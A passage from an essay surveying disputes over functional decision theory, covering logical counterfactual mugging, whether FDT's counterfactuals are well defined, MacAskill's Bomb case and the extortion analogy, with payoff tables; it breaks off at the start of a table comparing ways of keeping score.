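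With a coin, two consistent worlds fit what the agent knew before the toss. With a digit of pi there is only one, and only a lack of computing power stops her from recognising it. *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* argues that this difference is smaller than it looks. If the universe is deterministic, the coin couldn't have landed otherwise either. Omega's forecast can also be well defined in both cases if it predicts how the agent responds to an input, because she can respond to the message "the digit is odd" even if no consistent world contains an odd digit there. The post uses this to build a logical version of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent who pays whichever message she gets receives $9,900 and one who always refuses receives nothing.

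An agent who pays in logical counterfactual mugging has to assess the policy from a state in which she doesn't know the digit. Reverting to what she knew earlier may not give her such a state. Suppose she memorised 10,000 digits of pi as a child and heard about Omega only today. She has never understood the offer without knowing the digit, so she would have to choose from a state of mind that includes today's news but omits something she learned years ago.

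She also has to decide how much other mathematics to leave out. Demski's example is a large number produced by a pseudorandom process, where the bet is on whether it is prime. Let the number have 100 digits. Omega says that it is composite and asks for $100, and it would have paid $10,000 if the number had been prime. As with heads in the original problem, paying has a positive value if the agent's earlier probability for "prime" was above about 0.99%. Her answer changes as she does more arithmetic:

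| What she has worked out | Probability that it is prime | Value of the policy of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has 100 digits | 0.44% | −$56 | Refuse |
| It is also odd | 0.87% | −$12 | Refuse |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | 1.3% | $32 | Pay |
| It is composite | 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

None of these rows is obviously the right place to stop. Demski wants an agent who is ignorant enough to pay Omega in the standard case, but not so ignorant that she misunderstands the problem and does something random. He sees no clear line between the two.

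A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tried to avoid choosing a line by ranking proofs by length. The agent can find short proofs, Omega can find medium ones, and only a long proof settles the value of the logical coin. For each option, the agent looks for a short proof of what she would get on each side of the coin, then picks the option with the highest total. She can prove that paying gains her $10,000 on one side and loses her $100 on the other. She finds no proof of a higher total for refusing, so she pays.

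The commenter then found a flaw. An agent who can't determine the coin's value also can't prove that determining it is hard. For all she knows, a medium proof would reveal the value to Omega, and then Omega's rule, read literally, would reward everybody. She pays only because she has failed to work out what refusing would lead to. Demski replied that an agent who assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and improves them as she computes, could guess from experience that a particular coin's value is hard to determine. She might then think for a short, fixed time, choose a policy and keep to it. But the policy may be terrible if she stops while her probabilities are still poor, and if she thinks for too long, she learns the coin's value and refuses to pay.

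Another commenter suggested using Omega's ignorance in place of the agent's. The agent would ask how Omega came to choose this mathematical fact and assess the bet on that basis. Demski objected that she would then accept very bad bets. Omega might ask her for $10 because it would have paid her $1,000,000 in a world that it thought likely but she had always thought almost impossible. An agent who uses her own earlier probabilities has no reason to wish afterwards that she had chosen differently, and he sees no similar justification for using Omega's probabilities.

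Whether she should pay still depends on how Omega selects its facts. If Omega offers a reward if the second prime number is 4, she should probably refuse to pay, since the second prime is 3 and she can hardly imagine otherwise. She should also refuse if Omega searches for complicated false statements and bets only on those, even if she can't tell that any particular statement is false. If Omega uses a fair procedure that chooses true and false statements equally often, she should perhaps pay even when a statement looks absurd, because the policy of paying earns more across all the offers she might have received.

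### Two kinds of updatelessness

In his post, Demski distinguishes ignoring evidence to benefit oneself from ignoring it to benefit a self one might have been. He calls a case "all-upside" if the agent gains, in her actual situation, by choosing as she would have chosen earlier. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a Newcomb problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction herself. If she does so and treats the prediction as settled, she takes both boxes, and a predictor who can foresee this leaves the opaque box empty. If she chooses without using the prediction, she can take one box and find the million.

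Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside". The agent who pays on tails loses $100, and only the agent who would have seen heads gains. Whether the policy is a good one depends on the probability of heads, whereas in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma it doesn't:

| Case | When paying is the better policy beforehand | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, coin or digit | For any probability of heads or of an odd digit | All-upside |
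| Counterfactual mugging, $10,000 against $100 | If heads has a probability above 0.99% | Mixed-upside |
| Counterfactual mugging, $101 against $100 | If heads has a probability above 49.8% | Mixed-upside |
| Logical counterfactual mugging, $10,000 against $100 | If "odd" has a probability above 0.99% at the chosen stage of calculation | Mixed-upside |

A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who sees tails exists whatever she chooses, while in Agent Simulates Predictor a different choice can prevent her present situation from arising. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. In all-upside cases, committing rules out some possibilities and is certain to be an improvement, while in mixed-upside cases it is a gamble.

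This matters most when the uncertainty is mathematical. If nobody can say which state of ignorance is the right one, a policy that is best from all of them needs no further defence. Demski points out that a theory can handle the all-upside cases and still refuse to pay Omega, but he doubts that any natural theory would pay Omega and fail the all-upside cases. He suggests using separate methods, with a strong guarantee for all-upside cases and a weaker one for mixed-upside cases.

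Such a theory would be easier to define than full updatelessness, but an agent who followed it might still want to bind herself before Omega tossed an ordinary coin. Demski leaves open whether the right theory can remove that wish without being fully updateless, or whether decision theorists must give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what they wanted from it.

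## Second dispute: is there a fact about what else would change?

Some critics deny that FDT gives the agent definite advice, which both sides of the argument over Omega's $100 assume. To compare her options, an FDT agent must suppose that her decision function returns something it doesn't return, and work out what else would be different. The critics argue that there is no fact about what else would be different, so FDT recommends nothing, even in Newcomb's problem. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this his main objection in the 2026 essay *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*.

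### Supposing false mathematics

An agent whose function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem must suppose a mathematical falsehood to evaluate two-boxing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, raises three worries about such suppositions.

One problem with FDT's suppositions is that too much follows from them. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction, accepting whatever follows along the way, however absurd. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then "my function returns two boxes" implies that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars and that it holds a round square.

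William MacAskill raises a similar difficulty in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He tries to imagine the closest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he pictures a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value. An agent who reasoned like this would compare the results of her actual choice with an empty universe for every alternative, so almost anything she was going to do would look best.

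FDT's equation offers a way around both problems, because Pearl's do operator recalculates only what is downstream of the variable being set and requires no search for the closest consistent world. An agent who sets her function to "two boxes" changes the prediction and the contents of the box. She doesn't derive theorems from the new value, so she never reaches the round square. The sum 6,288 + 1,048 is still 7,336, because no arrow runs to it from her function.

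Schwarz also worries that FDT's suppositions make the agent's probabilities incoherent. While supposing that her function returns "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which entail that it returns "one box". An ordinary probability function can't be certain of some statements and also certain that one of their consequences is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives CDT's rule from simpler constraints on preference, carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires suppositions that keep probabilities coherent, and he seems to be right about the theorem. This is less of a problem for FDT itself, because its agent is already unsure of some sums and so never had ordinary probabilities. But FDT still lacks a worked-out theory of the probabilities she uses instead.

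His last worry is about what to hold fixed. Imagine an agent who must choose tea or coffee today and will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. If supposing that her function returns "coffee" today could also change what it returns tomorrow, she might choose a drink she dislikes to get a million dollars in an unrelated problem. Read literally, FDT's equation rules this out, because today's and tomorrow's inputs differ and so give different variables, and setting one doesn't change the other. But Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes want two decisions to change together. Their argument for going to the gym works only if today's decision and next week's count as the same output, even though the agent knows the date and so the inputs differ. The equation doesn't specify which differences between inputs to ignore.

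Schwarz wonders why the agent should suppose anything impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is false but could have been true. But then she would be following a related theory instead of FDT. That theory is updateless EDT if she treats being that kind of agent as evidence, and updateless CDT if she imagines a physical intervention that made her that kind of agent.

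### Where to draw the arrows

Restricting the agent to what lies downstream of her choice helps only if she knows what is downstream. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a predictor who forecasts her choice with an algorithm is probably not running exactly her algorithm. If hers in fact returns "one box", he sees nothing that could determine whether the predictor's would have returned "two boxes" if hers had, because both outputs are fixed mathematical facts. The same problem arises when comparing her algorithm with her brother's, or two successive versions of an AI model. A footnote in his own copy of the essay exempts algorithms whose outputs agree 100% of the time, so his argument still leaves FDT with an answer for algorithms identical to hers.

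Defenders reply that people reason well about false mathematical statements when they don't know the statements are false. A commenter on the essay gave the example of testing whether a large number is prime. In the standard test, a computer picks a random smaller number and uses it to run a check that a prime always passes. A composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. If an odd 100-digit number passes ten tests, its chance of being prime rises from about 0.87% to more than 99.98%. Working out the new chance requires the probability that the number would have passed if it were composite. If the number is in fact prime, that probability is conditional on something mathematically impossible, yet people still trust the result.

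This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that such suppositions are always meaningless. But it isn't enough for FDT, because the calculation conditions on the number being composite, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on her function's output. If she conditioned on that output, she would take it as evidence about her genes and her health, as an EDT agent does. The example also depends on ignorance. Once somebody factorises the number, the probability that it is prime is zero. An FDT agent who has worked out what she will do is in a similar position with her own function.

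Other commenters pointed out that causal reasoning also needs a rule for what to hold fixed. Someone who says that a match would have lit if she had struck it holds fixed that the match was dry but not that it stayed cold. Under David Lewis's theory, she considers the closest possible world in which she strikes it, which raises the question of what makes a world the closest. Pearl explains causes in terms of interventions, but it is hard to explain what an intervention is without mentioning causes.

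The comparison is fair, but causal claims have an advantage because one can strike other dry matches and see what happens, while nobody can run arithmetic again with a different result. An experimenter could give many agents different decision rules and record how a predictor treats them, but this would measure how their rules physically influence the predictor, which updateless CDT already counts.

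Yudkowsky and Soares accuse CDT of relying on impossible suppositions too, because they think its agent imagines her act changing while her decision function's output stays the same. Schwarz, quoted in the essay, rejects this. He argues that when a CDT agent considers taking one box, she imagines her decision function returning "one box" too, which is possible. Bentham's Bulldog adds that CDT doesn't hold the universe's initial conditions fixed, so its agent never has to imagine them determining one act while she performs another.

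This answer is harder to defend if the predictor's simulation is exact. Suppose the predictor ran the agent's own function and it returned "two boxes". A CDT agent who considers taking one box holds that result fixed while imagining that her function returns "one box". One function can't return both outputs for the same input. But she can say that in the imagined situation she runs a slightly different function from the one the predictor simulated, since her brain might have run a different function. Schwarz's defence therefore succeeds, although the agent has to imagine that the predictor simulated someone who differs from the person now choosing. FDT's supporters find that an odd way to evaluate an option.

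### How much precision the agent needs

An FDT agent may not need an exact answer. Let d be the amount by which the chance of a full box would be higher if her function returned "one box" than if it returned "two boxes". One-boxing is better when

d × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

that is, when d is above 0.001. If every sensible way of drawing the graph puts d somewhere between 0.3 and 0.98, they all recommend one box, and it doesn't matter that nobody can choose among them. One commenter on the essay described voting in the same spirit: an agent who knows how large an influence on similar voters would justify the trip needs only a rough estimate of her own. He regarded this as a difficulty with the world and not with the theory, and asked whether anyone had found a problem that FDT's supporters couldn't answer.

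One such problem is the button that kills psychopaths. Soares and Levinstein allow two graphs for it, and the graphs treat the choice differently. Another is Bentham's Bulldog's version of Newcomb's problem, which has lower stakes. The boxes may hold $2,000 and $1,000, so one-boxing is better only if d is above 0.5, and the range from 0.3 to 0.98 includes values that favour each choice. The defence also requires that some ways of drawing the graph are sensible and others aren't. Bentham's Bulldog says the only standard for telling them apart is how well the outputs correlate.

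### Two calculators

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact even about exact copies. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one doesn't, and omits it whenever the ordinary one does. For 6,288 + 1,048, the ordinary calculator shows 7,336 and the foreign one shows −7,336.

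If the minus sign on the foreign calculator means what it means here, that calculator works out the sum and reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how somebody interprets their symbols. The same would hold for an agent and a predictor's simulation of her. Under FDT, she should take one box on one interpretation of the simulation's symbols and two boxes on another, and he considers the choice of interpretation arbitrary.

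Pragmatic FDT doesn't depend on what the minus sign means, because it requires only a match up to relabelling, and adding or removing a minus sign is a simple relabelling. The same idea lets us treat every way of typing "2 + 2" as one input, and every arrangement of a screen's atoms that shows a 4 as one output.

Another commenter proposed that two processes count as running the same algorithm if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. This test doesn't mention interpretation. The calculators pass, since anyone who sees 7,336 on one can tell what the other will show. The commenter conceded that the test is useful only when the computation is hard enough for a shortcut to save work. This condition holds for an agent who is still deciding, because she doesn't yet know what she will do.

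He applied it to two programs in a prisoner's dilemma. One sits in a red room and is written in the programming language C. Her twin sits in a blue room and is written in an invented language, called c, in which capital and small letters swap meanings. She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that my procedure cooperates in my situation, and consider the complete record of the computation that leads it to do so.
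2. If I swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record, it is still a valid computation. So the procedure also cooperates when it is in a blue room and its twin is in a red one.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So my twin cooperates.

The same steps show that her twin defects if she does, so she cooperates. Her argument doesn't use statistics or require her to decide whether the two programs are "really" the same.

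This seems a sufficient reply to the calculator case. It doesn't extend to a predictor who has only a rough model of a person, because no such proof links the model to the person. It has limits even for simple programs because, as another commenter on the essay noted, no general method can decide whether two algorithms compute the same function. One can often prove that particular algorithms do, such as two sorting programs, but FDT also needs to handle algorithms that only sometimes agree.

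MacAskill's second argument applies if the standard for sameness is too easy to meet. On most accounts of computation, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped to the algorithm's states, and a complicated system may allow a great many such mappings. Some process in the US economy might happen to match an agent's decision procedure. If so, supposing that her procedure had a different output would require her to suppose that the economy was different too, and that difference might outweigh everything else about her choice.

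The reply from pragmatic FDT is that the agent needs a match she can exploit, and that nobody has proposed one between a brain and the US economy. This explains why the case doesn't come up in practice, but it gives no reason to ignore such a match if somebody found one. An agent who believed she could steer the economy by her choice of boxes would have good reason to exploit the match.

A stricter account of computation does more to answer the objection. A commenter recommended one by the philosopher David Chalmers, who describes a system as having many parts, each with its own states. Two systems match only if all their parts would change in corresponding ways, even in response to inputs that never arrive. By this standard, the economy would have to contain something close to a complete simulation of the agent's brain, so a chance resemblance would not be enough. The commenter was willing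 to accept that if the economy did contain such a simulation, the agent's choice would slightly change the economy.

Bentham's Bulldog raises another puzzle, about when two agents run the same algorithm. Someone who has been psychologically identical to the agent all her life plays a prisoner's dilemma against her and defects. If he is certain to defect, she does better by defecting too. But if she defects, they seem to run the same algorithm, so FDT tells her to cooperate. If she cooperates, they have acted differently, so they seem to run different algorithms, and she should have defected.

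The loop arises because, in the puzzle, whether the algorithms were the same depends on the agent's final act. The theory's supporters can say that it depends on how the two people work before they act. If they are deterministic copies with the same inputs, one can't cooperate while the other defects, so the threatened outcome never occurs. If they have the same psychology but differ in some detail that can change the choice, they were imperfect copies from the start, and the agent has to estimate how closely his choice follows the other person's. This is the problem of drawing arrows again, but it isn't a paradox.

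### A series of predictors

A predictor can predict people without running anything like their algorithm. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, so a predictor could do better than chance by asking where the agent comes from. She might also look up the agent's past choices, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing he will struggle to leave it behind. FDT appears to treat such links as mere statistical correlations and take both boxes. MacAskill objects that people who favour one-boxing don't usually ask how the predictor makes her prediction. If FDT takes one box only when the predictor simulates the agent or does something similar, it loses much of its original appeal.

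MacAskill then argues that FDT's advice must change suddenly somewhere between a statistical link and a genuine prediction. In his example, a physical process S, like the lesion in the smoking problem, both inclines people to take one box and puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Next he adds a person who looks at S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money there herself. He expects FDT's supporters to recommend one box in this case, because someone is now making a prediction. But this person might barely understand what she is doing, and one can imagine a long series of cases in which she understands slightly more each time.

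*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* rejects the expected answer. It argues that subjunctive dependence matters, not whether an agent makes the prediction. S does not model the decision, and neither does a person who merely reads S, so FDT takes both boxes in each case.

This deals with the added person but not with another series that MacAskill describes, in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor who thinks about the agent. FDT takes two boxes at the start of this series and one box at the end, so somewhere in between, a tiny change in the physical makeup of S must change FDT's advice.

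The author of pragmatic FDT accepts this and thinks that the advice changes more than once:

| Predictor | Pragmatic FDT's choice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Two boxes | The agent's choice can't change her nationality |
| Shrewd person with a good instinct | Usually two boxes | The link with the agent's choice is real but limited |
| Simulates the agent | One box | The simulation matches her decision process |
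| Simulates an agent sharp enough to notice | One box if simulated, two if real | The simulation and the real agent can respond differently |

On this view, each switch happens where a match that the agent can use appears or disappears. A Scot who keeps taking one box against the nationality predictor is making a mistake, because the predictor looks only at where he comes from. He could take both boxes and still find the million in the opaque one.

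The second row doesn't fit the theory's own arithmetic. Suppose the shrewd person's instinct has only a 5% chance of following the agent's decision, and otherwise she would expect two boxes. One-boxing is then worth 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, and two-boxing $1,000. So at the usual stakes, the agent should take one box against anyone with even a modest talent for reading people. "Usually two boxes" would be right only if the opaque box held much less.

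The same arithmetic helps with MacAskill's series, if dependence can come in degrees. Let d again be the difference that the agent's output makes to the chance of a full box, and let it rise gradually as S becomes more like a predictor:

| d | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.1 | $99,000 |
| 0.98 | $979,000 |

The recommended act still switches at 0.001, but at that point the two acts are worth the same, so choosing wrongly loses nothing. Every theory that compares expected values has switches like this. EDT has one where the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. FDT would have a worse kind of switch if an arrow in its graph had to be either wholly present or absent. For a process that is 99% accurate throughout the series, a trivial change in S would then make the advantage of one-boxing jump from −$1,000 to $979,000.

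Weighting removes the jump, but the agent needs a reason for the weights. Pragmatic FDT weights each match by the probability that it is real. This makes sense if the agent doesn't know how S works. But in MacAskill's series, she could know every physical detail of S and still not know whether to call it a model of her decision. If there is no further fact to discover, her probability isn't about anything. The alternative is to treat d as a measure of how far S depends on her function, but that requires an account of partial similarity between algorithms, which FDT doesn't have.

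### Correlation as a substitute

The simplest way to get a value for d is to use correlations. The agent asks how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm takes one box, and how much if she learned that it takes two. She doesn't yet know which it does, so neither supposition seems impossible to her. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this repair turns FDT into updateless EDT.

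The repair also changes the theory's answers. In the forum post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Omega only checks the agent's DNA for a "two-boxing gene". The repaired theory takes one box in this case, while FDT is supposed to take both. The repaired theory also refrains from smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT can't avoid the problem by counting only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. In his counterexample, an algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion, and if she does, it damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision now correlates with an algorithm's output, so the restricted theory implies that she shouldn't smoke, although smoking is as harmless as before. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity that depends neither on how well two algorithms'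 decisions correlate nor on irrelevant features, such as whether two people make the same jokes. He can't see what else it could depend on.

### The gene and the simulation

He also argues that such a measure would give the wrong answers even if someone found one. Suppose a gene correlates 99.9% with taking two boxes, but two-boxing doesn't cause the gene. In both of the following cases, one box is certain to hold $1,000, and the agent can take both boxes or only the other one.

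- **Gene case.** The predictor checks whether the agent has the gene. If she lacks it, he puts $3,000 in the other box. If she has it, he leaves that box empty.
- **Simulation case.** The predictor runs a simulation of the agent that is 99.9% accurate. It errs in exactly those cases where the agent's choice doesn't fit her gene. If the simulation takes one box, he puts $3,000 in the other box. If it takes two, he leaves that box empty.

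The two methods therefore give the same prediction for every agent. According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT takes two boxes in the gene case and one in the simulation case. This violates what he calls "equivalent predictions", the principle that if two methods always give the same predictions, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor used. He imagines both methods running at once and each sending a signal, with the money depending on whichever signal arrives first. Since the signals always agree, he thinks it can't matter which arrives first.

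Several commenters replied that FDT takes two boxes in both cases. The description of the simulation's errors supports them. An agent with the gene who takes two boxes fits her gene, so the simulation is right and returns "two boxes". If she takes one box, she doesn't fit her gene, so the simulation is wrong and again returns "two boxes". Going through all four possibilities gives:

| | If she takes one box | If she takes two boxes |
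|---|---|---|
| She has the gene | Simulation returns "two boxes" (wrong) | Simulation returns "two boxes" (right) |
| She lacks the gene | Simulation returns "one box" (right) | Simulation returns "one box" (wrong) |

In each row, the prediction is the same whatever she does. The "simulation" depends on the gene and not on her decision, so FDT's graph has no arrow from her function to the prediction. As in the gene case, she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and FDT satisfies the principle. The pair no longer appears in the author's own copy of the essay, although the conclusion there still lists the objection.

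The reply assumes that the pattern of errors would hold whichever choice the agent made. But perhaps the simulation does run her function, and its rare faults just happen to occur with people whose choices don't fit their genes. Then, if someone with the gene had chosen one box, the simulation would probably have done so too, and the two methods would have disagreed about her. On this reading, FDT does recommend one box in the simulation case, where it gives an expected payoff of $2,997 for one box and $1,003 for two. But the methods agree only by luck, and the principle is much less obvious in such cases. Any theory that separates dependence from correlation will sometimes treat two processes differently even though their results happen to coincide.

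Critics can also easily make the objection without the suspicious pattern of errors. If the gene and the simulation are each 99.9% accurate, with independent errors, they agree about 99.8% of the time. FDT takes two boxes when the gene makes the prediction and one when the simulation does, because only the simulation depends on her decision function. Anyone who thinks that a predictor's method shouldn't matter will find this almost as strange as the original claim. FDT's supporters have to defend treating the two cases differently, just as they have to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem but smoking in the lesion problem.

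### Which versions the objections reach

Standard FDT, policy-level FDT and updateful FDT differ in what they set and whether they update, but all three use arrows that run from a function's output to whatever depends on it. All the objections therefore reach them equally. Versions that replace those arrows escape some or all of the difficulties:

| Version | Supposes false mathematics? | Needs a standard for similar algorithms? | Can a trivial change in the predictor cause a large jump in value? |
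|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, policy-level and updateful FDT | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless dependence comes in degrees |
| Pragmatic FDT | Only within fixed limits | Yes, though it accepts partial and relabelled matches | Not if the weights change gradually |
| Evidential FDT | Yes, by conditioning on it | No | Not if its probabilities change gradually |
| Updateless EDT | No | No | Not if the correlations change gradually |
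| Updateless CDT | No | No | Not if the physical influence changes gradually |

Updateless EDT and updateless CDT avoid every objection here because the first relies on correlation and the second on physical influence. As a result, updateless EDT takes one box in the gene version of Newcomb's problem, and updateless CDT defects against a twin. FDT and pragmatic FDT are meant to cooperate with the twin and take both boxes in the gene version, which requires a relation narrower than correlation and wider than causation. A proof that two programs do the same thing supplies such a relation between them, but nobody has defined one for a person and someone who knows her well.

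## Third dispute: certain losses and what counts as doing better

Many critics would reject what FDT tells an agent to do even if she always knew what depends on her decision function. Their best-known example is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and kept the left box empty otherwise. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10^24) predictions. She left a note explaining that she had predicted the agent would take the right box, so she had put the bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will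 never face another predictor, so her choice can't affect anyone later.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, but a standard FDT agent takes the bomb. Let V be the value she puts on her life, in dollars, and suppose that she takes the left box whenever she sees that it is empty. She compares two settings of F(bomb), her response to seeing the bomb:

- F(bomb) = left: the predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, except once in 10^24 times. Expected loss: 10^-24 × V.
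- F(bomb) = right: the predictor plants the bomb, with the same rare exception. Expected loss: just under $100.

She doesn't condition on seeing the bomb, so the left box is better unless V is above about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

This violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything she sees by saying that one can restate the principle for near certainty, and that FDT violates that version too.

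FDT already breaks the principle when its followers leave $1,000 beside a million they can see. But they still get the million, and their policy nearly always brings about that situation. The bomb case differs because the agent's policy nearly always prevents the situation she is in, and she gets nothing in return for her death.

### What the simulation saw

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on his essay pointed out that FDT's advice depends on it. Suppose the simulation saw an empty left box. The prediction then depends on F(empty), and F(bomb) matters only on the rare occasions when the predictor errs. Taking the right box then loses $100 and taking the left box loses V, so an FDT agent takes the right box like everyone else. She takes the left box only if the simulation saw a bomb too, which later versions of the case stipulate.

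The advice also depends on how far she trusts the set-up. Someone who means to take the left box and then sees a bomb in it has seen something that should happen once in 10^24 times. A false note or a predictor who plants bombs for everybody would be more likely explanations. Let q be her prior probability that the bomb would be there whatever she chose. Being ready to take the left box then costs her about q × V on average, and being ready to take the right box costs $100. If V is $10 million, she should take the right box whenever q is above one in 100,000.

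Almost anyone would have larger doubts than that, so under FDT a real person should pay the $100. This may partly explain why the case is persuasive, since it is hard to imagine trusting a stranger's note to 24 decimal places. But MacAskill's agent has no such doubts, so under FDT she should choose to burn.

### What the other versions choose

| Theory | Box | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EDT and plain CDT | Right | The bomb is there whichever box she takes |
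| Updateful FDT | Right | She holds the bomb fixed, whether she conditions first or intervenes first |
| Standard and policy-level FDT | Left | Her output settles the prediction, and she doesn't condition on the bomb |
| Updateless EDT | Left | A rule of taking the left box is evidence that it will be empty |
| Updateless CDT | Left | Changing her rule before the simulation changes the prediction |
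| Disambiguative decision theory | Left | The worst totals are 10^-24 × V for left and about $100 for right |
| CDT, if she may be the simulation | Either | It depends on what she expects herself to do |
| Pragmatic FDT | Unclear | It depends on when she assesses her options |

(The total losses for disambiguative decision theory take paying nothing and surviving as zero.)

A CDT agent who may be the simulation will take whichever box she expects to take, assuming that she cares about the real agent and that the simulation saw a bomb. If she expects to take the right box, the real agent will see a bomb as well, so she is equally likely to be either. Taking the left box would then give her an even chance of dying and an even chance of saving the real agent $100, so she takes the right box. If she expects to take the left box, the real agent will almost never see a bomb, so anyone who sees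 one is almost certainly the simulation. Taking the left box then keeps the real agent safe, so she takes it.

For pragmatic FDT (p-FDT), the answer depends, as in transparent Newcomb, on when the agent assesses her options. If she is certain that the simulation matches her, the map "take the left box even if there is a bomb" compares with the baseline as follows:

| When she assesses them | That map | CDT baseline | Her choice |
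|---|---|---|---|
| Both before looking | −10^-24 × V | About −$100 | Left |
| Both after looking | −V | −$100 | Right |
| Map before, baseline after | −10^-24 × V | −$100 | Left |

Read literally, the theory's four steps seem to give the bottom row. On that reading, a p-FDT agent takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb, where taking only one, as FDT recommends, would have made her rich, and she takes the bomb here. Even on the readings that favour the left box, with V at $10 million she must be more than 99.999% sure that the match is real, because if it isn't, the bomb is there regardless.

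The theory's author defends taking the left box in Bomb by comparing the problem to extortion. But the author also writes that a p-FDT agent falls back on CDT when others use predictions to extort something from her. An agent who accepted both the comparison and this rule would pay the $100 instead of taking the left box.

### A firm that refuses to pay

Defenders accept that a good policy can lead to the agent's death. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, argues that a decision problem should include a definite procedure for getting agents into it, and that one should judge agents by how they do across the whole procedure. An experimenter would have to run about 10^24 trials before one agent who takes the left box faced a bomb. In nearly all the other trials, such agents would find the box empty and save $100 each.

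The p-FDT paper makes the same defence with a more familiar example. A criminal can encrypt a firm's data and demand $100 to restore it. He loses money if the firm refuses, because he has wasted his effort and attracted the police, so he first predicts what the firm will do.

| Bomb | Extortion |
|---|---|
| The predictor plants a bomb and leaves a note | The criminal encrypts the data and demands money |
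| The agent takes the right box for $100 | The firm pays $100 and recovers its data |
| The agent takes the left box and dies | The firm refuses and loses its data |
| The predictor spares people who would take the left box | The criminal spares firms that would refuse |

Criminals will rarely attack a firm that predictably refuses. If one misjudges the firm and attacks anyway, the firm loses its data, and the author considers this loss no more irrational than any other that comes with a sound strategy.

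The author acknowledges one addition to MacAskill's case, which is that the criminal has a reason to spare firms that refuse. The predictor in Bomb has no reason to spare anyone. This difference affects how much the comparison can prove, but not the arithmetic, which depends only on the rule connecting prediction and bomb.

Most of us approve of firms that refuse to pay partly because each refusal discourages the next attack. This is an ordinary causal benefit, so even a CDT firm might refuse. MacAskill's case removes this benefit by making the agent the last person alive. A firm's directors can also work out, before any demand arrives, that criminals prefer victims who pay, so a policy of refusing should help against criminals in general. But nobody could work out in advance whether dead predictors with no known aims would be more likely to spare people who take the left box or to blow them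 up.

Real criminals also make more mistakes. If the criminal is wrong with probability e about any firm, refusing is the better policy when

e × (value of the data) < (1 − e) × ransom.

If the data is worth $10 million and the ransom is $100, refusing is better only if e is below about one in 100,000, so a firm facing the stakes of Bomb should pay any criminal it is likely to meet. If the ransom is $1 million, the firm should refuse as long as e is below about 9%. The comparison supports refusing large demands from criminals who predict fairly well whether the firm will pay, which is a much weaker claim than the one it is meant to defend.

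It also won't persuade anyone who thinks the firm should pay once its data is gone. Schwarz describes a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on any future blackmailer. He calls it insane to refuse, because it is too late to avoid meeting the blackmailer. He admits neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

The p-FDT paper objects that cases like these, which set death or ruin against something trivial, frighten people into the safe answer. That seems fair, and one can lower the stakes. Suppose a device that fines whoever takes the left box $1,000 replaces the bomb, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. People who would take the left box even after seeing the device lose $10 on average, while people who would then take the right box lose $99. Someone who sees the device and still takes the left box loses $900 more than she needed to.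 Her choice looks odd but hardly insane, although it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as taking the bomb does.

One critic of FDT describes a case in which the loss is both large and common. A predictor puts everybody to sleep and wakes the agent only if it foresees, with 99.9% accuracy, that thirty years later she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. FDT tells her to cut it off. She can't blame a rare prediction error, because nearly every FDT agent who faces this problem wakes up and eventually loses a leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the leg in place of the payment. Most CDT agents never wake, so an FDT agent might think her thirty years were worth the leg, but she has already had them by the time she decides whether to cut it off.

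### Two ways of keeping score

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case mainly on the claim that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Here are two measures, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time in transparent Newcomb:

| Average over | Transparent Newcomb, FDT | Transparent Newcomb, CDT | Bomb, FDT | Bomb, CDT |
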